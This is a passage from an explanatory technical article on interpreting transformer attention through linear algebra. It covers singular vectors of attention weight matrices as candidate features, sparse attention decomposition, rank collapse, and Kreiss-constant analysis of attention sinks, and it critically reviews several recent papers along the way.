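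"Fingerprint" is harder to defend, because a fingerprint should identify its owner. In a RoPE model, strong previous-token heads typically have a high imaginary share, but so do heads before any training. With learned absolute positions, the small models' quickest solution was antisymmetric, and forcing symmetry on them caused the longest delay. Yet the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have the more symmetric kind of spectrum. Li points out that those models trained on about a thousand times more data. If that is the explanation, the spectrum depends on the length of training as well as on the position scheme, and the same head could have a different fingerprint at a different checkpoint. Li says the direct test would be to pretrain a larger model under the same penalties, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published one.

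## Do singular vectors correspond to features a person can name?

The eigenvectors of $W_{QK}$ are hard to interpret, but its singular vectors avoid the problem because each pair has one direction for each side of the matrix. Every matrix is a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where the $u_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $v_k$. For $W_{OV}$, piece $k$ takes the part of the attended token's vector that lies along $v_k$, multiplies it by $\sigma_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. For $W_{QK}$, piece $k$ adds $\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$ to the score between positions $i$ and $j$. A head in GPT-2 has 64 pieces of each kind. This singular value decomposition (SVD) would be very convenient if each direction were a feature, meaning a direction in the residual stream that stands for something a person can name, such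 as "is a colour".

### Reading a direction as a list of words

The simplest way to find out what a direction stands for is to translate it into tokens. The vector $u_k$ of a $W_{OV}$ has the same dimension as a residual stream vector, so multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token, and we can read off the highest-scoring ones. The same method works for an MLP matrix if we use the singular vectors on the side that reads from or writes to the stream. An informal 2022 study, which prompted much interest in the method, applied it to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers.

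The words in a list often shared a clear theme. In one head in layer 22, separate directions gave words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, one direction had words about fire at the top of its list and words about ice at the bottom. The bottom of a list matters as much as the top, because reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the piece unchanged. The direction with the largest singular value usually gave only very common or very rare tokens.

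The study labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, accepting a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The accepted share was higher in deeper layers. The study then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label, and about 70% to 80% passed. In the hand labelling, directions in the middle of the ranking by singular value were accepted more often than those at either end, whereas the pass rate for GPT-3's labels hardly changed across the first 30.

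Random Gaussian matrices gave no coherent lists, so the coherence is not an accident of the vocabulary. But this null model is weak, because a head writes only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and perhaps most directions in that subspace would give coherent lists. Reading the lists for random mixtures of a head's own $u_k$ would test this. Even a matrix that computes nothing can give coherent lists. In a table of how often each word occurs in each document, the singular vectors also tend to group related words.

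We can also test a direction by removing it, which means subtracting $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ from the matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction lowered the probability of "fire" more than removing the head's other directions did, and removing a direction for ice raised it. Part of this result follows from how the study chose the label. We call $u_k$ the fire direction because it raises the score of "fire", so removing it must directly lower that score whenever the head writes along it. The result also shows that the head does write along it on this prompt. Removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, possibly because other layers do similar work.

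The method failed completely on $W_{QK}$. The study suggested that attention often depends on syntax or position. An induction head, for example, does the same thing for every token, so no list of words describes what it matches.

### Equal gains and crowded features

There are also two mathematical reasons to doubt that singular vectors are features. Suppose a head copies two features with the same gain:

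$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane can serve as the singular vectors. The features themselves, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are one valid choice, and $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, rescaled to length 1, are another. We can therefore use the SVD to find which plane the head copies, but not which directions in it are features.

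Exact ties are unlikely after training, but near-ties are almost as bad. With gains of 3.01 and 2.99, the singular vectors are again the two features. But setting both off-diagonal entries to 0.02, less than 1% of either gain, turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees.

A trained head's singular values differ. In the 2022 study, the 64 singular values of an example $W_{OV}$ fell roughly exponentially, to about 0.6, and the authors thought them far enough apart to avoid the ambiguity in singular vectors that equal values cause. Whether they are depends on how large a change to the weights we consider negligible. If 64 values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each is only about 4% smaller than the one before. A slightly different training run could then mix neighbouring vectors, even if the overall pattern stayed the same.

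The second objection is that singular vectors must be perpendicular, while features need not be. A stream with 768 dimensions has at most 768 perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that by letting them overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. Suppose three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a head copies them with gains of 3, 2 and 1. The SVD of the head's matrix gives only two directions. The first is 15 degrees from the strongest feature, and the second is 15 degrees from the line of the weakest. The middle feature is 45 degrees from both. If the head copies all three equally, the two singular values are equal and the singular vectors can be any perpendicular pair in the plane.

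So the SVD cannot find every feature in a model with superposition. It may still find the features that matter to one head if those features are few and perpendicular to each other.

### A model whose features are visible

It is hard to check whether the feature directions are perpendicular in GPT-2, because nobody knows its features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (ICML 2026), Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore trained a toy model in which the features are visible. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen features. The model has to reconstruct which features are present, and its one attention head has to attend when the query's token contains one particular feature and the key's token contains another. The model learns both the feature directions and the head's weights.

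With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features form ten opposite pairs. With a head that uses one pair of features, $W_{QK}$ has a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors point along those two features. Both features also become perpendicular to all the others. In a larger case, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of different importance, all 40 features in those pairs line up with singular vectors, and more important pairs have larger singular values. During training, the most important pair lines up first.

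Franco and colleagues also prove a version of this. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features a query's token can have, and let the columns of $Y$ be those of a key's token. If only the pair $x_1, y_1$ matters, training leads to

$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,(XX^\top)^{-1} x_1\, y_1^\top (YY^\top)^{-1}$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ are multiples of the identity, and the singular vectors are exactly $x_1$ and $y_1$.

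This explains less than it seems to. When features overlap, no matrix can give a score of 1 if both features are present and exactly 0 otherwise. The proof instead takes as its target the best least-squares approximation to those scores, which is the matrix above and already has the alignment. It then shows that training recovers this matrix and no other.

The theorem also covers only one pair. Three features 120 degrees apart are evenly spread, but as we saw, the singular vectors do not match them when a head uses all three. With several pairs, the singular vectors align with the features only if the features become perpendicular, and another theorem gives conditions under which they do. That theorem relies on a penalty for overlap between features, which the toy model's reconstruction task provides.

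The toy model has only one head, so its features can shift to align with that head's singular vectors. GPT-2 small has 144 heads reading from the same residual stream, each with 64 query-side singular vectors, for a total of 9,216 directions in 768 dimensions. The features that matter to any one head could still be perpendicular to each other, but a feature that matters to many heads would have to align with a singular vector of each. The study leaves this case open.

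Real features are probably also spread very unevenly. Franco and colleagues used the directions learned by sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for GPT-2's features. These networks are trained to describe each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. On a scale where 0 is perfectly even, the directions scored between 10 and 55, depending on the layer, but the theorem for approximate alignment only gives a useful guarantee below about 0.11.

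They therefore tested uneven features directly, by fixing the toy model's features at scores of up to 50 and training only the head. The average cosine between a feature and the closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, which they describe as good. In the toy model's ten dimensions, a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors, so the alignment at the uneven end is better than chance but not impressive. Correcting the singular vectors for the unevenness, as the formula above suggests, improved the alignment considerably. Doing so in a real model would require estimating how its features are distributed.

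A head may also need to recognise more pairs than it has dimensions. In a toy head with five dimensions and up to ten pairs, the least important features all shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value, while most of the other vectors still matched one feature each. Superposition inside a head can therefore leave some singular vectors interpretable.

### A few terms make up the score

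Without known features, researchers need an indirect sign of alignment. Franco and colleagues use what they call sparse attention decomposition. They split a score into its 64 terms,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

after subtracting the average score of the other tokens, since only differences between scores affect the softmax. If the singular vectors are features and a pair of tokens has only a few that matter, then only a few terms should be large.

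They tested this on indirect object identification, the task that Adhikari simplified, in which the model must pick the name that occurs only once. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the score in heads that earlier work had linked to this task, and the terms became sparser during training. In GPT-2 small, a few terms were also enough for most heads over 128 prompts. The sparsity disappeared when they kept the singular values but rotated the singular vectors at random, which rules out the possibility that a few large singular values produce it by themselves.

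However, the count of terms can be misleading, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −2, the total is 1 and the first term alone reaches it, even though all four are similar in size. The control used a different measure that compares the sizes of the terms, so it avoids this problem.

A more basic limitation is that sparsity can occur even when singular vectors don't align with individual features, although such alignment would produce it. A head's score could depend on a few singular vectors that each mix several features, as long as those features tend to occur together. Franco and colleagues mention a related possibility, that some singular vectors follow directions that are overrepresented among the features. The rotation control can't exclude either case, because random directions would miss a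 mixture just as they would miss a single feature. The result is therefore good evidence that singular vectors are natural coordinates for these heads, but weaker evidence that each one corresponds to a feature a person can name.

### Naming the directions that attention uses

To find out whether a person can name the feature a singular vector represents, one has to look at what the vector responds to. In the companion paper *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this for individual prompts. They start with a head that attends strongly to some token and split the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote. They then project each contribution onto each singular vector of the head's $W_{QK}$ and estimate how much each resulting "signal" raises the attention weight. They remove signals, most influential first, until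 the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that wrote the signals gives a circuit, a graph of the components that led to the model's answer on that prompt.

Most of the selected signals use only one singular vector. The circuits are also much smaller than those from an earlier version of the method. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

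They named the signals without using the vocabulary. For each signal, they searched a large collection of text for pairs of tokens that activate it strongly and had a language model describe what the pairs have in common. They then had a language-model judge use the description to tell strong examples from random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge found that strong examples fit the description significantly more often than random ones.

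| Model | Signals | Median accuracy of the judge | Share interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

Features from sparse autoencoders had a median accuracy of 0.76 in earlier work. This suggests that the 2022 study failed on $W_{QK}$ at least partly because it used word lists, since many directions of the same kind can be described when we look at them in context. But the criterion is lenient, and the authors say it separates signal from noise rather than measuring how good a description is. The share is also lowest in the largest of the three models, which is discouraging for using the method on current models. All the signals come from 100 prompts for one task, so the figures may not hold for ordinary text.

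Removing the selected signals lowers the head's attention by construction, because the method keeps removing signals until attention falls. A separate ablation tests whether the signals matter for the model's answer. Removing subsets of them often measurably affected performance on indirect object identification, while the stream vectors kept almost the same direction and length. This is evidence that the model uses these directions, regardless of how we label them.

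The method also reveals differences that a list of heads would not show. The circuits in GPT-2 small vary strongly with the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M vary more with small changes in wording. The models reuse the same components for the same task in different languages, but the signals between those components often differ.

### Several jobs inside one head

If a head's singular vectors are separate features, one head could do several jobs at once. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested this in GPT-2 small by learning which directions a task needs. They gave every singular direction of every attention and MLP matrix a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights so that as many as possible were small while the model's predictions stayed the same.

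| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gendered pronoun | 97% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Later year | 95% | – | – | 0.33 |

In the third task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. Ahmad and colleagues consider the reconstruction faithful in all three tasks. That is reasonable for the pronoun task, but an exact match of 0.33 is hard to call faithful.

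For $W_{OV}$ and the MLPs, "removing" a direction means replacing its activity with activity from a similar prompt that has a different answer. The experiment therefore finds the directions that carry the *difference* between the two prompts. The model could not run on the remaining 3% to 9% of directions alone.

The learned selection preserved the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values. This is expected, since only the learned selection was trained to preserve them. A stricter comparison would train the same kind of weights on randomly rotated directions within each head. If preserving the predictions then took many more directions, that would show that the singular vectors themselves matter, and not only that each task depends on a small part of the model.

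Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, which earlier work had described as a "name mover" because it attends to names and copies them. Its most important directions in $W_{QK}$ seemed to do different things. The 7th direction separated names from actions, with an average activation of +3.5 for names such as "Mary" and −4.4 for words such as "gave". The 28th responded to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention than at later ones. The 1st responded almost only to the first token of the text, so it probably produces an attention sink.

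These descriptions are sensible, but they are labels based on how the directions respond to one kind of sentence, in which names and actions are most of what there is to distinguish. The natural test would be to remove only the 7th direction and see whether the head starts attending to verbs. This could also show whether the 7th and 28th directions have separate functions, since both respond to names.

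Some directions in $W_{OV}$ push the prediction towards "he" or "she". Ahmad and colleagues intervened by replacing the activation along these directions with its average for the opposite gender, and report that they could flip the model's predictions with perfect accuracy. But the flips became nearly complete only when they also multiplied the singular values by a large factor, 20 in one of their experiments. The directions can therefore control the pronoun, but at their normal strength, other parts of the model evidently also influence it. The paper's limitations section says that the method doesn't yet fully establish what each direction causes.

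### Directions in images

Vision transformers test how far the idea extends, because they have no vocabulary for interpreting a direction. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) labels the singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ more coarsely, by whether they respond to a patch's position or its content. The position part of a patch's vector is the average vector at that position over 5,000 images, minus an overall average. The content part is what remains of the vector for a particular image after subtracting the overall average and the position part.

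The study compared a model trained on labelled images with DINOv2, which learned without labels. In both, content accounts for most of the interaction between patches. Most singular directions clearly belong to one type of interaction. Some respond to left-right or top-bottom position, while others link parts of an object.

To check the split, the study trained linear classifiers to recover a patch's position from its content part, and they did no better than chance. This result was almost guaranteed, because subtracting each position's average leaves all positions with the same average, and a linear classifier can only use differences in averages. The content part may still contain information about position that a linear classifier can't detect, for example if patches vary more at some positions than at others.

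The types therefore describe averages reliably, but "content" covers everything that changes from image to image. A direction that carries content is much less specific than a direction for "wheel" or "ear". The main results are also descriptive, and none shows how removing a direction affects the model's output.

### Does a large singular value mean importance?

It is natural to start with the largest singular values, since they are the best summary of the matrix. Keeping the ten largest gives the closest possible matrix of rank ten. But a head's behaviour also depends on what the stream contains. In a term of the score, the singular value is only one of three factors:

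$$\sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term with $\sigma_k = 10$ and components of 0.1 on each side equals 0.1, while a term with $\sigma_k = 1$ and components of 2 and 3 equals 6. An attention head can therefore use a feature through a small singular value if the feature is large in the residual stream.

In the Pythia heads that Franco and colleagues examined, the largest contributions to a score often came from among the smallest singular values. In DINOv2, directions with small singular values carry more content in deeper layers. The direction with the largest singular value was often the least interesting one, corresponding, for example, to common tokens in $W_{OV}$ or to the first position in head 9.6. Someone who looks only at the top few directions of each head could easily miss what the head does for a task.

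Random-matrix theory gives another way to judge a singular value, by comparing it with what random weights would produce. The singular values of a large random matrix with independent entries fill a predictable range. For a 64 by 768 matrix, if we scale the entries so that the squared singular values average 1, the range is

$$1 \pm \sqrt{64/768}, \quad \text{or about } 0.71 \text{ to } 1.29$$

$W_{QK}$ is a product of two such matrices, so with random weights its singular values would all lie between about 0.51 and 1.66, less than a factor of 3.3 apart. A value well above or below this range is a sign of learning. A small singular value can mean that training has suppressed a direction or made a precise adjustment to one that is very active in the residual stream.

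Singular values inside the range are harder to interpret. The simplest model of training adds a weak learned pattern to random weights, so singular vectors inside the range would be mostly noise. But training changes vectors as well as values. Almost all of GPT-2's heads differ clearly from Li's null model, which has the same singular values. A head's singular values could look entirely random while its singular vectors match the stream very well.

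The singular values are therefore a poor guide to which directions to study. A better method is to rank directions by their contributions on actual text, which takes one pass through the model, and then remove the top ones and measure the effect on the model's predictions.

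## Do the eigenvalues of the attention matrix describe how information moves between tokens?

In a causal language model, the eigenvalues of the attention matrix $A$ mostly don't describe how information moves between tokens. The causal mask makes them equal to the diagonal entries $A_{ii}$, the weights that tokens give to themselves. For a text of 128 tokens, $A$ also contains 8,128 weights that link a token to an earlier one. We can tell from the eigenvalues how much attention each token gives to earlier tokens in total, but not which of them receive it.

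A perfect previous-token head and a pure attention sink therefore have the same eigenvalues, as in the three-token example. One eigenvalue is 1, because the first token can attend only to itself, and the rest are 0. In models that read in both directions, such as BERT and most vision transformers, the eigenvalues also depend on the attention weights between different tokens. Most theoretical work on attention eigenvalues concerns these models.

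### Attention as a random walk

Each row of $A$ contains non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so we can treat $A_{ij}$ as the probability that a walker at token $i$ moves to token $j$. This is a Markov chain, and $A^k$ holds the probabilities for $k$ steps. If the walker can get from any token to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, the probability of finding it at each token settles to a value that doesn't depend on where it started. The second-largest eigenvalue determines how slowly this happens. A value near 1 often means that the tokens form groups in which the walker stays for a long time.

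In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) develop this reading for image models. They rank tokens by the steady state, which they call TokenRank, after Google's PageRank. A token ranks highly if it receives attention from tokens that also receive a lot. They give more weight to heads with a large second eigenvalue, because that eigenvalue tends to be very small in random attention matrices. Using this weighting and two steps of the walk, they separated objects from backgrounds with a mean average precision of 94.3, against 90.5 for the best earlier method. They scored slightly lower on another standard measure, the overlap between predicted and true regions (70.2 against 71.0).

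They also tested TokenRank by removing attention to the highest-ranked tokens, a few at a time, and measuring how fast an image classifier lost accuracy. In the table, a lower number means accuracy fell faster, so the ranking is better.

| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Best ranking that uses one step | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
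| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank does best in all four model families, but by only 0.01 in three of them. The one-step rankings, which sum the columns of $A$ or take one of its rows, therefore already capture most of what the steady state offers. This makes sense because the model never applies the same matrix twice. Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention implements only direct influence between tokens.

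In a causal model, the steady state is uninformative. The walker can only stay where it is or move back, so it ends up at the first token in practically every head, trained or random. TokenRank would rank the first token highest and leave all the others tied at zero. Erel and colleagues add occasional random jumps when a matrix has no unique steady state. This would break the ties, but the ranking would then depend on how often the walker jumps. The second eigenvalue is also a poor summary of the head, because it is the largest weight that any token after the first gives itself. A single such token with a self-attention of 0.9 makes it at least 0.9, regardless of the other weights.

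### Do all tokens end up the same?

If attention keeps averaging tokens together, then after enough layers every position might hold the same vector. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a table with identical rows has rank 1. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that it happens very fast in a network of attention layers without MLPs or skip connections. (A skip connection is what adds a layer's output to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream.) Let $r$ measure how far the token vectors are from being identical. For a layer with one head,

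$$r_{\text{new}} \le c\, r^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the head's weights. With $c = 1$ and a starting value of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007.

The cube appears because $A$ changes as the tokens become more alike. Similar tokens have similar queries, so all the rows of $A$ are nearly the same and every token receives nearly the same average. The differences between rows shrink with $r^2$ and act on token differences of size $r$, which gives the factor of $r^3$. The collapse is therefore much faster than the eigenvalues of any fixed $A$ would suggest.

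The bound guarantees a collapse only when $r$ is small enough. With $c = 1$ and $r = 2$, it would allow $r$ to grow to 8. In experiments, collapse was more common than the bound guarantees. Dong and colleagues ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on Wikipedia biographies and found that without skip connections, the token vectors quickly became almost identical in both trained and untrained models. Skip connections prevented this by keeping the original vectors in the residual stream.

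Skip connections also let information pass through few heads or many. Dong and colleagues isolated routes of different lengths in three small models trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find convex hulls. Routes through a single head accounted for much of the predictive power, while predictions from long routes were little better than chance. High powers of $A$ and long products of attention matrices may therefore describe routes that a trained model hardly uses.

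The proof also doesn't cover the causal mask. Suppose two tokens hold the values 0 and 1, and all scores are equal. Without a mask, both tokens hold 0.5 after one layer. With a mask, the first token stays at 0 and the second goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The difference halves at each layer, as the eigenvalue of 0.5 implies, and there is no cubic collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) derives an upper bound on the speed of collapse that is looser for causal attention than for full attention, and takes this as a sign that the mask slows collapse. A looser bound can't establish that by itself, but the example supports the same conclusion. The paper also proves that for some value matrices, tokens still converge exponentially even with layer normalisation.

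Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, look at long texts instead of many layers. Before training, the scores are random, and $A$ is close to a plain average over all $n$ tokens plus some noise. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, and for large $n$ all the others are at most about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\sigma$ depends on the size of the initial weights. With $\sigma = 1$, the limit is 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000. As the text gets longer, this spectral gap widens, and even a single layer makes all tokens nearly the same. The proposed remedy is simply to subtract $1/n$ from every entry of $A$, which removes the plain average. The proof assumes perpendicular token vectors, but the gap also appeared in untrained BERT-type encoders reading real sentences, where the vectors aren't perpendicular.

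This result from Nait Saada and colleagues covers initialisation but not training, and it assumes there is no causal mask. In a causal model with equal scores, the $i$-th token averages over the first $i$ tokens, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The second eigenvalue stays at 1/2 however long the text is.

### What softmax does to large and small scores

Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, propose a reason why attention in trained models might also have only a few dominant directions. (This is Mengda Li, not the Li whose work on $W_{QK}$ appeared earlier.) They replace a head's table of scores with a simpler one that has the same singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without a mask, softmax turns each diagonal entry into

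$$A_{ii} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + n - 1}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, softmax turns a singular value of 10 in the scores into 0.96 and a singular value of 4 into 0.05. The change happens around $\log n$, which is 6.9 here. Rows with singular values well above this keep their own direction, while rows with singular values well below it all become the same plain average and together contribute only one direction. The scores of a GPT-2 head have at most 64 nonzero singular values, so only a small share of the directions can survive in a long text.

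With a causal mask, the averages differ from row to row and more directions remain. Li and Yao measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. If the number of large scores is fixed and the other scores stay bounded, the stable rank approaches a constant without the mask and grows like $\log n$ with it.

The exponential in softmax explains why a few large scores can crowd out many small ones. But the diagonal table is a drastic simplification because every large score in it is a token's score with itself, which guarantees large eigenvalues. A previous-token head has its large scores just beside the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are close to zero. Li and Yao acknowledge the problem and give an example of two score tables with the same singular values, where one produces attention with one dominant direction and the other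 produces attention with two.

They also compared the model with GPT-2. As the texts grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the median distance between the singular values of real attention and those of the simplified version fell from 0.30 to 0.09. But this distance counts all singular values equally, and most are small in both versions. The median stable rank at 1,024 tokens was 1.18 for real attention and 27.5 for the simplified version, so real heads typically have one dominant direction.

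Attention sinks are the likely reason. If the first token receives an average share $m$ of the tokens' attention, the largest singular value of $A$ is at least $m\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With $m = 0.5$ and 1,024 tokens, this lower bound is 16. In the simplified causal model, the largest singular value never exceeds $\sqrt 5$, or about 2.2.

### Growth before decay

The powers of a non-normal matrix can grow a lot before they shrink toward zero, as in the earlier example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8. We can use the pseudospectrum to predict this growth. For a small $\varepsilon$, it contains every number that can become an eigenvalue when we change the matrix by less than $\varepsilon$. These numbers all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original eigenvalues if the matrix is normal, but they can lie much further away if it is not.

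Take that matrix again and change its zero entry to 0.01:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0.01 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.17. A change of 0.01 has pushed it 0.17 beyond 1, which is 17 times the size of the change. The Kreiss constant $K$ is the largest such ratio that any change can produce, as *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) explains. For this matrix it is about 17. The Kreiss matrix theorem connects it to the powers:

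$$K(A) \;\le\; \max_k \|A^k\| \;\le\; e\,n\,K(A)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value, $n$ is the size of the matrix and $e$ is about 2.718. In the example, the theorem bounds the peak norm of the powers between 17 and 93, which fits the earlier peak of about 27. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) adds that this peak can be arbitrarily large even when all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

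### Subtracting the sink

Li applied these tools to trained attention matrices in the second of his preprints. He first shows that the ordinary Kreiss constant is useless here. Let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones and let $e_0$ be the vector with a 1 for the first token and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $P = \mathbf 1 e_0^\top$ is then a pure sink, in which every token attends only to the first. For any causal attention matrix, $AP = P$ because the rows of $A$ sum to 1, and $PA = P$ because the first token can only attend to itself. If we multiply out $(A-P)^k$ and use these two facts, nearly everything cancels, and we get exactly

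$$A^k = P + (A - P)^k$$

So $P$ remains however many times we apply $A$. Its largest singular value is $\sqrt n$ because it copies one vector into $n$ positions, so the Kreiss constant is also at least $\sqrt n$. Li used texts of 128 tokens, for which $\sqrt n$ is 11.314. The Kreiss constant of every matrix he measured, trained or random, matched this value to three decimals.

Anything the model has learned must therefore be in $A - P$. This difference has a clear meaning. $P$ gives every position the same vector, so $(A-P)^k$ contains whatever is left of the differences between tokens after $k$ applications. Li computes the Kreiss constant of $A - P$, the deflated constant, and compares it with a null model that shuffles the weights in each row among the positions the token may attend to. The shuffle keeps each row as concentrated as it was but destroys sinks and previous-token patterns.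 (It also moves weights on and off the diagonal, so the null matrices have different eigenvalues.)

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Significantly below the null | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
| Significantly above the null | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| Correlation of previous-token score with excess over the null | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of previous-token score with attention to the first token | −0.52 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

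Most heads lie below the null, and these are mainly sinks. Li correctly concludes that sinks damp transients, meaning temporary growth in the differences between tokens, but much of this follows from algebra. For a pure sink, $A - P$ is zero and the deflated constant is 1, the lowest possible value, so any head close to a pure sink must score low. The census adds a count of such heads. The last two rows also raise a problem for using the deflated constant to find previous-token heads, because the amount of attention to the first token, a simpler measure, is about as strongly related to them.

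GPT-2's main previous-token head, 4.11, has a deflated constant of 9.6, but its shuffled version has 9.1, so almost any head with such concentrated rows would score this high. The pseudospectrum of 4.11 also has a ring close to the circle of radius 1, which the shuffled version doesn't reproduce. A perfect shift over 128 tokens behaves like the earlier Jordan block. A weight of only 0.001 in the corner would move its eigenvalues to a circle of radius 0.95, but the mask keeps that weight at zero. The ring is therefore a sign of a shift, but not of a fragile head. The shift is easier to see in the weights just below the diagonal.

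Two other heads in GPT-2, 1.10 and 11.8, are the only ones in which the norm of the powers of $A - P$ grows before it shrinks. It peaks at 15.6 at the 19th power in head 1.10 and at 15.9 at the 64th in head 11.8. Li finds that these powers map the contrast between the first two tokens to all later positions. The size of the peak suggests copying rather than amplification. If 127 positions all end up with the second token's vector in place of the first's, the norm is $\sqrt 2 \cdot \sqrt{127}$, or about 15.9.

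Li says that the eigenvalues of these heads are near zero and don't reflect this behaviour, but the eigenvalues can't all be near zero. For the second token's content to fill the later positions after 64 applications, at least one early token must attend almost entirely to itself, and the weight it gives itself is an eigenvalue close to 1. In any case, GPT-2 has only 12 layers and never applies a head 64 times.

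The deflated constant of a head also depends on the text. For induction heads in GPT-2, it is between 1.0 and 1.6 on ordinary text, where they mostly attend to the first token. It is between 2.0 and 2.8 on repeated random tokens, where they no longer attend mostly to the first token. This partly explains why the fixed weights are a poor guide to which heads perform induction.

The measure has one advantage over the spectrum of $W_{QK}$. $A$ shows what a head does on a text, whichever weights produce it. Li had trained small models with and without a penalty on the sine terms of RoPE, which led to previous-token heads with very different weights. All 16 heads scored above their null.

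### Differences between tokens over depth

A model applies many different attention matrices in sequence, so Li's most important experiment uses products of different matrices instead of powers of one. For each layer, he averages $A$ over the heads and subtracts $P$. Since $P$ behaves the same way with every causal matrix, the product of these differences is exactly what remains of the token differences after all layers of averaged attention. He compares this with the estimate based on eigenvalues, which he gets by taking the largest eigenvalue in each layer, excluding the forced 1, and multiplying them together.

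| Model | Layers | What remains | Eigenvalue estimate | Ratio | Ratio in the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{7}$ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{6}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | $9.7 \times 10^{-22}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-33}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |

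The eigenvalue estimate is too low by a factor of roughly $10^7$ to $10^{11}$, because smaller errors multiply across layers. In GPT-2, an average layer keeps about 53% of the difference, while the estimate is 13%. In Llama, the figures are 22% and 10%. Each layer's estimate is too low because it includes only what a token keeps at its own position and leaves out content that survives by moving to another position.

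Li describes this as a learned failure that is absent in the null model. The last column supports this only for GPT-2. In the shuffled versions of Pythia and Llama, the eigenvalue estimate is too high by factors of about 1,300 and 17 million. So eigenvalues are unreliable for these shuffled matrices too, and training changes the direction of the error.

This calculation leaves out the skip connections. It gives a difference of only $10^{-21}$ between Llama's tokens after 32 layers, which is effectively zero, yet Llama still distinguishes its tokens. When Li includes the skip connections by averaging each matrix with the identity, as attention rollout does, the remaining difference in GPT-2 is 0.41, and the eigenvalue estimate is too low by a factor of about 300. That error is still large, and it is probably more relevant to a real model than the factor of $10^7$.

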